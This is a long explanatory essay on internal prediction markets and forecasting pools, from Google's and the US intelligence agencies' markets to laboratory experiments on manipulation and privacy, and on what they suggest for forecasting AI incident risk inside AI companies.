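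Google's markets covered more than 60% of its quarterly goals, but the company left out some projects because information about them was too sensitive for everyone to see a price. It also ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions, because accurate forecasts of them could have amounted to inside information. The most serious AI risks would often raise similar concerns. A company could limit trading to people who already have access to the evidence, as Koch limited it to 58 invited employees, but fewer outsiders could then bet against an optimistic team.

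## Why companies stop running internal prediction markets

Few companies kept their internal markets, even when the forecasts were good. Yagudin and colleagues listed 27 well-known organisations that had tried them, including Boeing, Chevron, Microsoft and Siemens, and found that most used them only briefly. HP's market seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with Caltech ended, and Google's first one closed after its founders left. According to a 2009 Economist article quoted on the blog Market Designer (2009), such markets had spread beyond technology companies but had not become mainstream management tools.

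Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote their review for Upstart, an AI lending company that was considering a prediction market, and advised against a company-wide one. They were much more confident that such markets fail to catch on than about why. The possible reasons fall roughly into two groups: markets may threaten people's careers, or they may not be worth the trouble.

### Google's second attempt

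In 2020 a group of Google employees, including the software engineer Dan Schwarz, launched a new market called Gleangen. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, reported more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees on Covid-19, engineering milestones and new technology. Google's first market had attracted about a seventh as many people.

The new design suited people who had never traded. Employees could click to say that a probability should be higher or lower, or enter a range and how confident they were in it. The software turned each answer into offers to buy and sell, with the probability as the price and the confidence as the volume, and matched opposing offers. Successful forecasters earned badges, a place on a leaderboard and the right to make larger bets, which gave them more influence over the price. Anyone could propose a question,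 but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that a team of moderators had to rewrite many of them, because most people are bad at writing questions that resolve clearly.

Schwarz and Taylor judged the market fairly accurate on its first 200 yes-or-no questions. They sorted the questions into ten probability bands averaging about 20 each, which is too few to test calibration closely.

The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to the forecasts. Employees most often used them to work out when they would have to return to the office. Schwarz, who left Google in 2022, still called Gleangen the company's "current" market in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), so it may have survived its founder's departure, unlike Google's first market.

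Anthropic has also built an internal market. Kubinec (2025, *Prediction markets*) cites a report by The Information that employees at both companies can bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Neither company appears to have published results from these markets on catastrophic risk.

### What a public price takes away from a manager

Robin Hanson, who designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, tried to sell internal markets to companies. He recalls in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the companies weren't interested, though they usually didn't doubt that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate.

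Hanson argues that companies stop running these markets because a public price makes it harder for managers to revise their story about a project. A manager needs a coalition of supporters to keep a large project going, and a sudden drop in the forecast could break up that coalition. If the project fails, colleagues look for someone to blame, and the manager is safer if no record shows that well-informed people had doubts. If a market among NASA engineers had put the risk of the early shuttle flights at 1 in 10, the agency's John Shannon could not have said there was no way to know how dangerous they were.

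Suppose a project has a 50% chance of failing. Its manager would lose 10 points of standing if it failed and nobody had predicted it, but 30 if a public market price had shown that failure was likely, because she would have to explain why she carried on. Suppose also that the market's warnings would help her team cut the chance of failure to 25%. The company should want the market, but the manager's expected loss would rise from 5 points to 7.5.

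Managers may also want uncertainty. Hanson argues that people work harder on a deadline when they are unsure they will meet it, so a market price that puts their chance at 5% or 95% could reduce their effort. In *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that bosses find it hard to suppress warning signals that have become standard, such as cost accounts. Internal markets are not standard, so a manager can turn one down without looking evasive.

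In Marginal Revolution's *Why don't more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen thought a market would make it too obvious how badly most managers predict the future, and would turn many employees into "losers" in a place where morale matters. Yagudin and colleagues add that people who have bet on a project's failure may start hoping for it.

Some evidence counts against Hanson's explanation. Google's executives tolerated low prices on their own hiring goal, and one joked about them. Many companies buy software that forecasts project schedules or which staff will leave, and those forecasts can embarrass managers too. Hanson's main evidence is his experience as a salesman, but a customer who doubts a product may politely say only that it isn't needed.

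### Why employees shade their forecasts

Even if managers welcome a market, employees may not reveal what they believe. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, shows how a well-meaning boss can end up with staff who repeat the boss's opinion. In the model, a company pays a worker to investigate something but has no objective way to check the result. The boss therefore investigates too, and pays the worker more the closer her report comes to the boss's own finding. This works well when she has no idea what the boss thinks, because careful work is then her best way to match the boss's finding. But if she has some idea, she earns more by shifting her report towards the boss's view.

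Suppose an engineer's evidence suggests that her boss, looking independently, would estimate 30%. She then hears a remark suggesting that the boss's estimate is 5%. If she trusts the remark as much as her own evidence, her best guess at the boss's estimate is 17.5%, and reporting that number earns her the most. The boss can't correct for this without knowing what she heard. In the model, this happens without any bullying or flattery. Prendergast concluded that a company that badly needs the truth may do better to weaken the link between pay and performance, although its staff will then have less reason to investigate carefully.

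An internal market pays people according to what happened instead of what their boss thinks, so it removes the incentive to agree with the boss on questions that resolve within a few months. It helps much less with catastrophic risk, where the event may never happen and the boss's opinion may be the only available standard for judging forecasts. The market's rewards, such as Google's small raffle prizes, also have to compete with salaries and promotions.

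Forecasters may distort their forecasts even when their listeners will see the outcome. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed two motives for this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

One problem is that forecasters want to look well informed. Suppose everyone expects sales of 100 units, and an analyst has private evidence pointing to 120. If she gives the two equal weight, her honest forecast is 110, and listeners who think she is honest will infer that her evidence pointed to 120. But she expects sales of about 110, so she will probably look more skilled if they believe her evidence pointed there, and she says 105. Once listeners expect this, they stop trusting her exact figures. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she can then convey only rough information, such as whether her estimate is above or below the general view.

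The other motive, winning a contest, pushes forecasts the opposite way, because prizes for the top few reward boldness. To win, the analyst should avoid numbers near 100, where most of her rivals will be, and forecast above 110. A leaderboard like Gleangen's gives people some reason to do this, although nobody seems to have published evidence that they did.

A company can reduce both problems by paying every forecaster according to a proper scoring rule, but it can't stop colleagues from judging a lone pessimist by their forecast on a single question.

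### Hiding each person's bet

The obvious remedy is to let employees bet anonymously. According to the Institute for the Future, people who do so don't have to worry about what their peers or bosses think, provided the organiser takes proper precautions. HP's traders used ID numbers. In *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) asked how much protection a betting mechanism can guarantee. They were concerned about employees who are afraid to bet against their own team, and thought this fear might explain the optimism in Google's prices.

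The standard is differential privacy, which a mechanism meets if changing one person's report changes the probability of anything the others can observe by no more than a fixed factor. If that factor is close to 1, observers learn almost nothing about any one person's report.

They started with a mechanism in which each person states a probability and stakes some money. Everyone receives a Brier-type score from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and each person's profit is their stake multiplied by their score minus the group's average. Suppose the three engineers from the first section stake 100 tokens each. If no incident happens, the two optimists win 5.9 tokens between them. Profits always add up to zero, so if the optimists compare results, they can tell that the third engineer lost 5.9 tokens and calculate that she reported 30%.

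Cummings and colleagues proved that if a mechanism pays out exactly what it takes in, it can't hide one bettor's result from all the others, because they can always add up their own results and work out the missing one. The only way to hide it is to make each person's profit almost unrelated to what they reported, which leaves nobody with a reason to be accurate.

Cummings and colleagues therefore let the operator break even only on average. In the private version, the operator replaces each score in the group average with a randomly drawn high or low value, and a better score makes the high value more likely. Each person's own score still counts in full towards their profit, but the operator shrinks all the scores so that nobody can lose more than they staked. Honest reporting remains the best strategy. At a privacy factor of about 2.7, an example they suggest may be acceptable in practice,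 the engineers' average profits fall to 63% of what they were.

| Engineer's report | Standard profit if incident | Standard profit if none | Average private profit if incident | Average private profit if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −17.6 | +3.1 | −11.1 | +1.9 |
| 5% | −11.8 | +2.8 | −7.5 | +1.8 |
| 30% | +29.4 | −5.9 | +18.6 | −3.7 |

If no incident happens, the engineer who said 30% has a 69% chance of a high draw. If she had said 5%, the chance would have been 73%, so even a colleague who saw the draw would learn very little about her estimate.

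The drawback is that the random draws add noise to profits. With three bettors, they typically move each person's profit by about 36 tokens when no incident happens, about ten times the average loss they are meant to hide. With 100 bettors, they move it by about 6 tokens. The mechanism also hides only the reports, not the stakes. The simplest extension that hides stakes too would cut average profits to about 5% of the standard level for ten people who may each bet between 50 and 100 tokens.

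A company can instead pay each person by their own score, regardless of how others do. Cummings and colleagues note that this easily keeps reports private from other participants, but they set it aside because the operator would have to fund the payments and people could profit by opening several accounts. Neither problem matters much to a company, which can afford the payments and knows who its employees are. This favours a forecasting pool over any arrangement in which colleagues win money from one another.

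Exchanges are harder to make private. With an automated market maker, anyone who watches the prices can work out the size of every trade. If the operator added random noise to the prices, traders could profit by buying contracts that the noise had underpriced. For a broad class of such market makers, Cummings and colleagues proved that the operator can limit its losses only if the privacy factor, which is larger when privacy is weaker, grows faster than the number of trades, so the protection soon becomes worthless. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2018) later presented a market that avoids this result, but it needs many participants to keep its prices accurate.

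None of these methods hides a report from whoever runs the system. If the safety team's managers run the pool, team members have to trust them not to look at individual reports.

In a small team, colleagues can guess who placed a bet. Suppose five people can bet on whether anyone will get around a model's safeguards, and the price jumps overnight after one of them bets. Each of the others has four suspects. If one suspect complained about the safeguards last week, and colleagues think this makes her four times as likely as any other suspect to have placed the bet, they will put the chance that it was her at 57%. In practice they would probably be surer than that.

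The company could publish only the team's average forecast, but one person in a team of five can move that average by up to 20 percentage points. The standard way to protect each person's forecast is to add random noise to the average, in proportion to the most that one person could change it. At the same privacy setting as before, the published figure would typically be off by 20 points, enough to hide the difference between 5% and 30%. With 1,000 forecasters, the error would be about 0.1 points. If only a few people understand a danger, an AI company therefore can't mathematically guarantee their privacy and also learn much from their combined forecast.

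Written explanations make people even easier to identify. Yagudin and colleagues suggested that Upstart consider the Delphi method, in which participants make anonymous forecasts, read one another's reasons and forecast again. The reasons are often the most useful part for a company, but on a team of five most people would recognise who wrote them. Organisers also tend to ask people who gave surprising answers to explain them, as Anthropic did in follow-up messages to respondents in its staff surveys.

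### Whether the forecasts were worth their cost

Sempere, who wrote the review with Yagudin and Lifland, doubted that office politics was the main reason companies stopped using markets. Sempere argued that if markets were as good as their supporters said, companies such as Google and Microsoft would have kept them after the first trials. Companies pay for software that forecasts sales and supply chains, so they don't object to accurate forecasts in general. Yagudin thought that companies overlook many good management techniques, which makes their rejection of markets weaker evidence that markets don't work. Lifland was unsure how much the rejection showed.

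Markets also take up a lot of employees' time. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a question, for a total of $1,000 to $40,000. They roughly guess that Google's first market cost $1.5 million in wages (with a range of $50,000 to $15 million), or about $5,600 for each of its 270 questions. They also point out that even a 20% improvement in decisions might be too small for anyone to notice.

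Companies often find the most valuable questions the hardest to ask. Google kept its most sensitive goals off its first market, and its chief economist, Hal Varian, gave the example of a possible acquisition. If the few people who know about an acquisition bet on it, everyone who sees the price becomes an insider under securities law. Hanson (2007) argued in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that these rules may discourage companies from trying internal markets. Good questions are also scarce, and Schwarz told the interviewer Collier in *Behind the scenes* that writing and resolving them is one of the main bottlenecks in forecasting.

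Schwarz has also come to doubt that public prediction markets are worth their costs, because people can now get good answers from AI models. This objection is strong for public questions such as interest rates, but much weaker for a flaw that one engineer has noticed and not written down, because the model has no access to that information.

A founder's departure doesn't show which explanation is right, because the founder may have been protecting a market that threatened managers, or may have been the only person who cared about a market of little value. The example of Gleangen suggests that managers may not need to close a market that makes them uncomfortable, because they can ignore it.

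A market on a major release costs an AI company little compared with what is at stake. Suppose delaying a model would cost $2 million and a security incident would cost $20 million. If the estimated risk of an incident is 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, so the company should release the model. Now suppose a market has a one in ten chance of showing that the risk is really 30%, and would otherwise show that it is about 2%. At 30%, the expected loss is $6 million, so a delay would save $4 million. The market is therefore worth $400,000 on average, ten times the review's highest cost for a question, but it is worth nothing if the managers would release the model whatever the market price.

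## The US intelligence agencies: an exchange against a forecasting pool

Intelligence agencies have to estimate the chances of coups, wars and weapons tests, sometimes from secrets that only a few people may read. Since 2003 the US government has cancelled one exchange before it opened, run another for ten years on a classified network, and paid for the first large experiment to compare an exchange with a forecasting pool.

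### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, an exchange on the future of the Middle East. Traders would have bet real money on measures of eight countries' economic growth, political stability and military activity, and on American involvement there. Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, also wanted traders to bet on combinations of events. A price could then have shown, for example, how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect the kingdom's stability.

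The project's website gave more lurid examples, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the plan, which Wyden called a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The senators found it repugnant to profit from deaths, and critics added that terrorists could bet on their own attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, resigned within weeks.

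Betting limits would have dealt with much of the worry about terrorists profiting. A $50 bet at a price of 1% could win at most about $5,000, which is little to a terrorist group, though it might mean more to an employee who could cause a security incident. Limits don't stop people from finding such bets repugnant, and an AI company whose staff bet on a catastrophe would risk the same headlines.

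### A market on the classified network

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tried again. With the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, it opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the agencies' classified network. Only government intelligence staff could trade, and they used points because money would have created conflicts of interest and let traders profit from a crisis.

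*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, took over the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was not a research agency's job, and funding ran out in 2020.

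Samotin and colleagues asked 25 officials what had gone wrong. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts, while only 8% said the tools were hard to use. One official speculated that mid-level managers feared a system that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Trading for points removed the motive to cause an event, but a trading record could still embarrass the trader, and a good record seems to have done little for anyone's career. The researchers found most of the officials through earlier forecasting projects, so the percentages don't represent intelligence staff in general.

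### Randomly assigning people to an exchange or a pool

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also funded a public tournament, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program. Research teams recruited volunteers and competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions the intelligence agencies chose, from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best formulas were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Most such events don't happen, which makes this figure less impressive. On a set of 99 similar questions that two other researchers drew from intelligence reports, always answering "no" would have been right 82% of the time.

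Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 of the project's volunteers to an exchange or a forecasting pool, where they forecast 261 events over two seasons. The exchange used an order book, and people in the pool forecast either alone or in teams. The organisers ranked the traders by earnings and the people in the pool by Brier score. Random assignment solves a problem with the sports comparisons, where exchanges may have done better than bookmakers because they admitted better-informed people.

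In both seasons the exchange's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the pool's forecasts. When the researchers combined the team forecasts with a better formula, the result was more accurate than the exchange's prices. Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* describes teams of up to 15 people who worked on their forecasts together.

The formula gave older forecasts less weight, gave people with better records more weight, and recalibrated the result, typically by moving it away from 50%. The example of the three engineers in the first section shows how much such choices matter. Suppose the colleagues who said 2% and 5% did so six weeks ago, and the third engineer said 30% today. If a forecast loses half its weight every two weeks, the average rises from 12.3% to 24.7%. If the third engineer is new and the organiser also halves her weight until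 she has a record, the average falls to 21.2%. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 then lowers it to 12.2%, close to the original 12.3%.

Each step is defensible, and any of these four figures could have been the pool's published forecast. The Good Judgment Project could tune its formula on hundreds of resolved questions, but a company with twenty would largely be guessing. Without tuning, the company would have to use something like the simple average, which did worse than the exchange.

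The pool's advantage over the exchange was largest early in long-running questions. A likely reason is that a trader who buys a contract months before the answer ties up money that could earn a quicker profit elsewhere, whereas stating a probability ties up no money. Most questions about serious AI risks would also stay open for a long time, which favours a pool.

A company can combine an exchange with a forecasting pool. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), people stated a probability each time they traded. After the researchers applied the project's formulas to these probabilities, the results were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and combining them with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. An internal exchange could collect such probabilities by adding one box to its order form.

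### Elite forecasters

Each year the Good Judgment Project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them in their own teams. The 2017 comparison excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

*Crowd Prediction Systems*, later work by the same group, compared small elite crowds with larger ordinary ones, on exchanges and in team pools. The elite crowds were more accurate in both settings, and exchanges and pools were about equally accurate. The group also found that Hanson's logarithmic market maker beat an order book, especially on questions that attracted little trading. The 2017 experiment had used an order book, so it probably understated how well an exchange with an automated market maker could do on such questions.

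If choosing the right people matters more than choosing the structure, a company should put its effort into finding its best forecasters. This is hard in a small group, since the top 2% of a 50-person safety department is one person. A company that asks twenty questions a year would also have less evidence of who forecasts well than the project did, because its volunteers had about 130 questions a season.

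### Outsiders against analysts with secrets

A newspaper columnist, working from a leak, popularised the claim that the project's forecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by about 30%, although the analysts could read classified information. Penn Today makes the same claim about the superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, traced the evidence to a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, which compared forecasts of 139 events.

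| Source of forecast | Access to secrets | Accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The project's best formula for its pool | No | 0.15 |
| The classified market | Yes | 0.23 |
| The project's own market | No | About the same as the classified market |
| Simple average of the project's pool | No | Notably worse than the classified market |

The best formula's error was about 35% lower than the classified market's. But its forecasts came from a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so the study can't show how superforecasters alone would have done. Goldstein's team also tried about twenty formulas and chose this one after seeing the results. They said several others were within 2% of it, which suggests luck in choosing among formulas explains little of the gap.

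A more serious problem is that the comparison replaced both the analysts with outsiders and the exchange with a pool. Nobody seems to have published a test of a pool that combines analysts' forecasts with a well-tuned formula. In the one comparison that gave both groups the same structure, a market, outsiders and analysts did about equally well.

The scoring rule may also have helped the pool, as technicalities and colleagues point out. The tournament averaged the daily Brier scores for each question over the days it was open, then averaged across questions. If an event happens early, the question closes and each forecast made before then counts for more. Forecasters therefore gain by exaggerating the chance of events that would close a question early. For example, a forecaster who believes that a security incident has a 5% chance of happening within 90 days, and is equally likely on any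 of them, gets her best expected score by reporting 21% on the first day. The tournament rewarded the pool's members by this score, while both markets used the logarithmic rule, which doesn't have this flaw. A company can avoid the problem by dividing each question's total score by the full 90 days, however early the question closes.

### The market against written reports

Most intelligence analysts don't trade or state probabilities. They write reports with phrases such as "moderate confidence" or "cannot rule out". *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified market with such reports. IARPA funded the study, and Lehner later joined the agency.

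The researchers took 41 well-regarded reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each reflecting the consensus of analysts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions. For example, if a report warned of widespread violence between two groups, the matching question could be whether, before a set date, they would have a confrontation that killed at least 100 people within a week. Market administrators posted the questions. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probability that each report implied for the matching question.

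The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. A manager who reads in a safety review that a serious incident "cannot be ruled out" may be just as unsure how likely the review's author thinks one is.

Stastny and Lehner measured the average gap between each forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). It was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports, and the market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions. The market had access to later news, because administrators posted each question at least 13 days after its report came out. But the market's lead was smaller on questions with longer delays, and the readers were still less accurate than the market when they reinterpreted the reports in light of current events.

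In a published commentary, *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the study had mostly measured the five readers' own judgment. The readers had given a probability for each event before opening the report on it, and Mandel argued that they could not then set that estimate aside. He found a correlation of 0.52 between these probabilities and the ones they thought the reports implied. He also found that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's.

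| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report as interpreted, with current events | 0.238 |
| Report as interpreted | 0.252 |

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same events will be correlated even without bias. Anyone's guesses about Toronto's monthly temperatures will correlate with a weather website's figures because summers are hotter than winters, so the guesses will also correlate with the person's reading of the website, even if they copy its figures exactly. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared one reader's beliefs with another reader's interpretations, since neither could influence the other. That correlation averaged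 0.26, against 0.43 within the same reader, so they estimated that bias explained only about 12% of the variation in interpretations.

This mostly addresses the concern about contamination, but not Mandel's other finding, that five people working alone matched a market with thousands of participants. The difference between their first forecasts and the market's was far too small to be statistically significant. The market looked better on the average gap, where the readers' own forecasts scored 0.371, but that measure is not a proper scoring rule. Mandel adds that traders choose their own questions and when to update, while analysts who write reports usually can't, so even if the market had clearly done better, that would not show that trading was the cause.

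Both sides' forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so giving every event a 0% chance would have produced an average gap of 0.18, much lower than the market's 0.302. Forecasting 18% every time would have produced a Brier score of about 0.15, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. Of the 15 events that the market priced between 60% and 80%, 4 happened. The questions came from reports written to warn about dangers, and traders may have taken the fact that a question was asked as evidence that the event was likely. An internal market on AI incidents could overstate risks in the same way if its questions came from the safety team's list of worries.

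### What access to secrets added

These studies provide little evidence that classified information helped forecasters much. The classified market did no better than the project's own market, whose traders had only public information. After reading the classified reports, Stastny and Lehner's readers became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that chance could explain.

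The exception is the 37 cases in which a reader moved away from the report's apparent conclusion. In 32 of them, the new forecast was more accurate than the original. For example, one reader began at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and dropped to 25%. Stastny and Lehner suggest that the evidence in the reports was useful even where the conclusions were not. A company that collected only its experts' final probabilities would lose this evidence.

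Secret information may also have been of little use on the agencies' questions. Administrators usually settled the questions from news outlets such as the BBC and Reuters, so they concerned events that outsiders could follow and reason about. In a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues, someone who co-wrote the 2021 white paper *Keeping Score* noted that nobody knows whether analysts traded in their own fields, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The same commenter cited experiments showing that people give information more weight when they believe it is secret, which could make analysts overconfident in what they had read.

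Outsiders have much less to work with when the answer depends on a hidden decision. Warren Hatch, who runs the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, acknowledged in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* that its forecasts add little when officials will base their decision on classified data. A flaw that only one engineer has seen is much more like that case than like an election or a border clash, so outsiders' strong record in geopolitics is a poor reason for an AI company to rely on them for its own incidents. technicalities and colleagues put a 40% probability on the idea that, in complex fields such as machine learning, it might be better to start with competent specialists than with generalists.

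### Cosmic Bazaar

The UK government opened Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, the same year the American market lost its funding. Brooks and Rosenzweig class Cosmic Bazaar as a forecasting pool rather than an exchange. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, using only public information. Excluding classified information let the platform admit many more officials, as well as allies. Half of the 18 American officials who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion on this also preferred an unclassified platform.

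It is unclear whether British officials act on the forecasts. Samotin and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers study Cosmic Bazaar to learn how a platform's design affects its use, but no such study appears to have been published by December 2026. The officials Samotin's team interviewed thought that a senior champion would matter more than the design. Sixty percent of them supported requiring analysts to mention a crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it, though others warned that this would become box-ticking.

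Ukraine may be making more direct use of a pool. The Swedish Defence Research Agency runs a pool called Glimt with the Ukrainian government. According to a July 2026 opinion article in Jewish World Review, Glimt sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers around the world directly to Ukrainian intelligence, the first time a state has built public forecasting into its wartime decisions. But the American market also showed analysts its prices every day for ten years, so delivering forecasts to an intelligence service is weak evidence that anyone acts on them.

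## Experiments with traders paid to mislead

The intelligence tournament had thousands of volunteers, who had little to gain from a wrong forecast. At an AI company, only three people may understand a question, and one of them may want a particular answer published. Economists have recreated both problems, small groups and participants with a motive to mislead, in the laboratory, where they know the right answer and can measure how far a group's answer is from it.

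### Groups of three

In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (2008), Healy, Ledyard and colleagues had Caltech students forecast coin flips in groups of three. In the simple version, the experimenters randomly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group estimated the chance that another flip would land heads. The complex version used three coins in an unknown order, one of which tended to match another. Students saw three to seven flips of all three coins, and the group estimated the chances of all eight possible results.

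The groups used an order book, a betting pool, Hanson's automated market maker or a repeated poll. In the poll, each student stated probabilities five times and saw the group's average each time. Everyone in the group then received the same payment, based on the logarithmic score of the final average.

The table gives the average distance between a group's final probabilities and those that someone who had seen every flip would calculate. It also shows how often a group beat a forecast based only on the coins' known odds.

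| Method | Error, simple problem | Error, complex problem | Beat the known odds, simple | Beat the known odds, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 38% | 0% |
| Automated market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 | 36% | 25% |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39% | 4% |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 41% | 31% |

The order book had the smallest error on the simple problem and the largest on the complex one. With eight contracts to watch, students concentrated on a few, making 46% of trades in the two busiest contracts and 8% in the two quietest. The chance of three tails was 32% whatever the coins' order, so any student could have calculated it, but the order book mispriced it more than any other method did.

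The betting pool produced no forecast in 4 of the 32 simple rounds and 9 of the 32 complex ones, because nobody bet. The automated market maker and the poll avoided this by paying students more than they put in. The last person to trade with the automated market maker set the forecast, so a poor final trade could spoil it. In the poll, a poor final report usually did less damage, because the other two students' reports diluted it. Students also had no reason to mislead each other in the poll, since all three earned the same amount. Healy and colleagues counted 14 apparent attempts to mislead on the order book, 12 in the betting pool, 5 with the automated market maker and 3 in the poll.

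A single yes-or-no question about a security incident resembles the simple problem, on which the order book and the poll did about equally well. A company that also wants to know how the incident would affect a product launch and a regulator's decision must estimate the odds of eight combinations, which favours the poll. The evidence is thin because only four groups used each method on each problem, and the poll's lead over the automated market maker on the complex problem could be due to chance. Even the poll usually did worse than the coins' known odds, so a company should compare a tiny group's forecast with the historical rate of similar incidents before relying on it.

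The poll's shared payment doesn't show which participant was right, and it removes the motive to mislead only if nobody has an outside interest in the answer.

### Why paying traders to push the price can fail

In a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, which Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) summarise in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so together they knew the answer. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. Everyone knew these traders had a reason to push the price up, the others allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate than without the bonuses.

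The experiment took its design from a 1988 study by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, whose results Hanson's team reproduced. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) repeated the 1988 study with more data and largely failed to reproduce its results, although a modified market did combine traders' information reliably. The failure suggests that such markets don't always work well even without manipulators.

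In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who saw the market but had no information of their own, much like executives watching an internal price. The asset was worth 0 or 100, and each trader had a clue that was right two times in three. Some traders earned a bonus for every observer who guessed a particular value. They tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

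Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can even improve a market. The manager in the first section spends 179 tokens pushing the price of a security incident from 30% back to 5%. Anyone who agrees with the engineer's 30% can now expect to profit by pushing the price back up. If manipulators often create such chances to profit, other people have a reason to investigate the question and trade on what they find.

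In the model, traders know that a manipulator wants a certain price but not exactly which one. They correct for the push they expect, so it has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part works like random trading, which informed traders can profit from. More uncertainty about the manipulator's target can therefore make prices more accurate on average.

The engineer's side also needs less cash, because contracts on an unlikely event are cheap. She can undo the manager's 179-token trade with 30.5 tokens. But the same price difference helps someone who wants to exaggerate a small risk, because a colleague needs almost six times as many tokens to push the price back down.

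In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson expects real-money markets to become more accurate as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate them, if almost anyone can trade. An internal market on a confidential risk doesn't meet that condition, because the company can't admit everyone who might want to investigate.

The theory also works better if informed traders act quickly, but someone who can trade repeatedly might bluff or wait, as the first section described. *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) tested this in laboratory markets that used Hanson's scoring rule, without paying anyone to move the price. Theory predicts that traders with complementary clues, which are worth more together than separately, will delay and bluff more. When students traded in a fixed order, those with complementary clues did delay more, but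 they did not bluff more. When students could trade at any time, neither prediction held.

Markets in which people traded in a fixed order were more accurate overall. A company could easily give each employee a turn, but everyone would then know who had moved the price.

### When manipulation works

Deck, Lin and Porter designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each received 300 units of cash and a clue, correct two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. In 16 of the 20 trading periods, a manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money. The manipulator knew the asset's true value and kept no trading profits, but earned more when the forecasters watching the market put more money on the wrong answer. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods.

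The correlation between the average price and the price justified by all the clues together was 0.69 without manipulators, 0.59 when the traders had extra cash, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Forecasters who had never taken part before did worse than guessing, with a correlation of −0.51 between their choices and the truth.

The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although they had no reason to seek them. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on manipulators losing money to better-informed traders, but here the manipulators were the best-informed traders. In a company, the manipulators could be managers who know about a breach and want to hide it.

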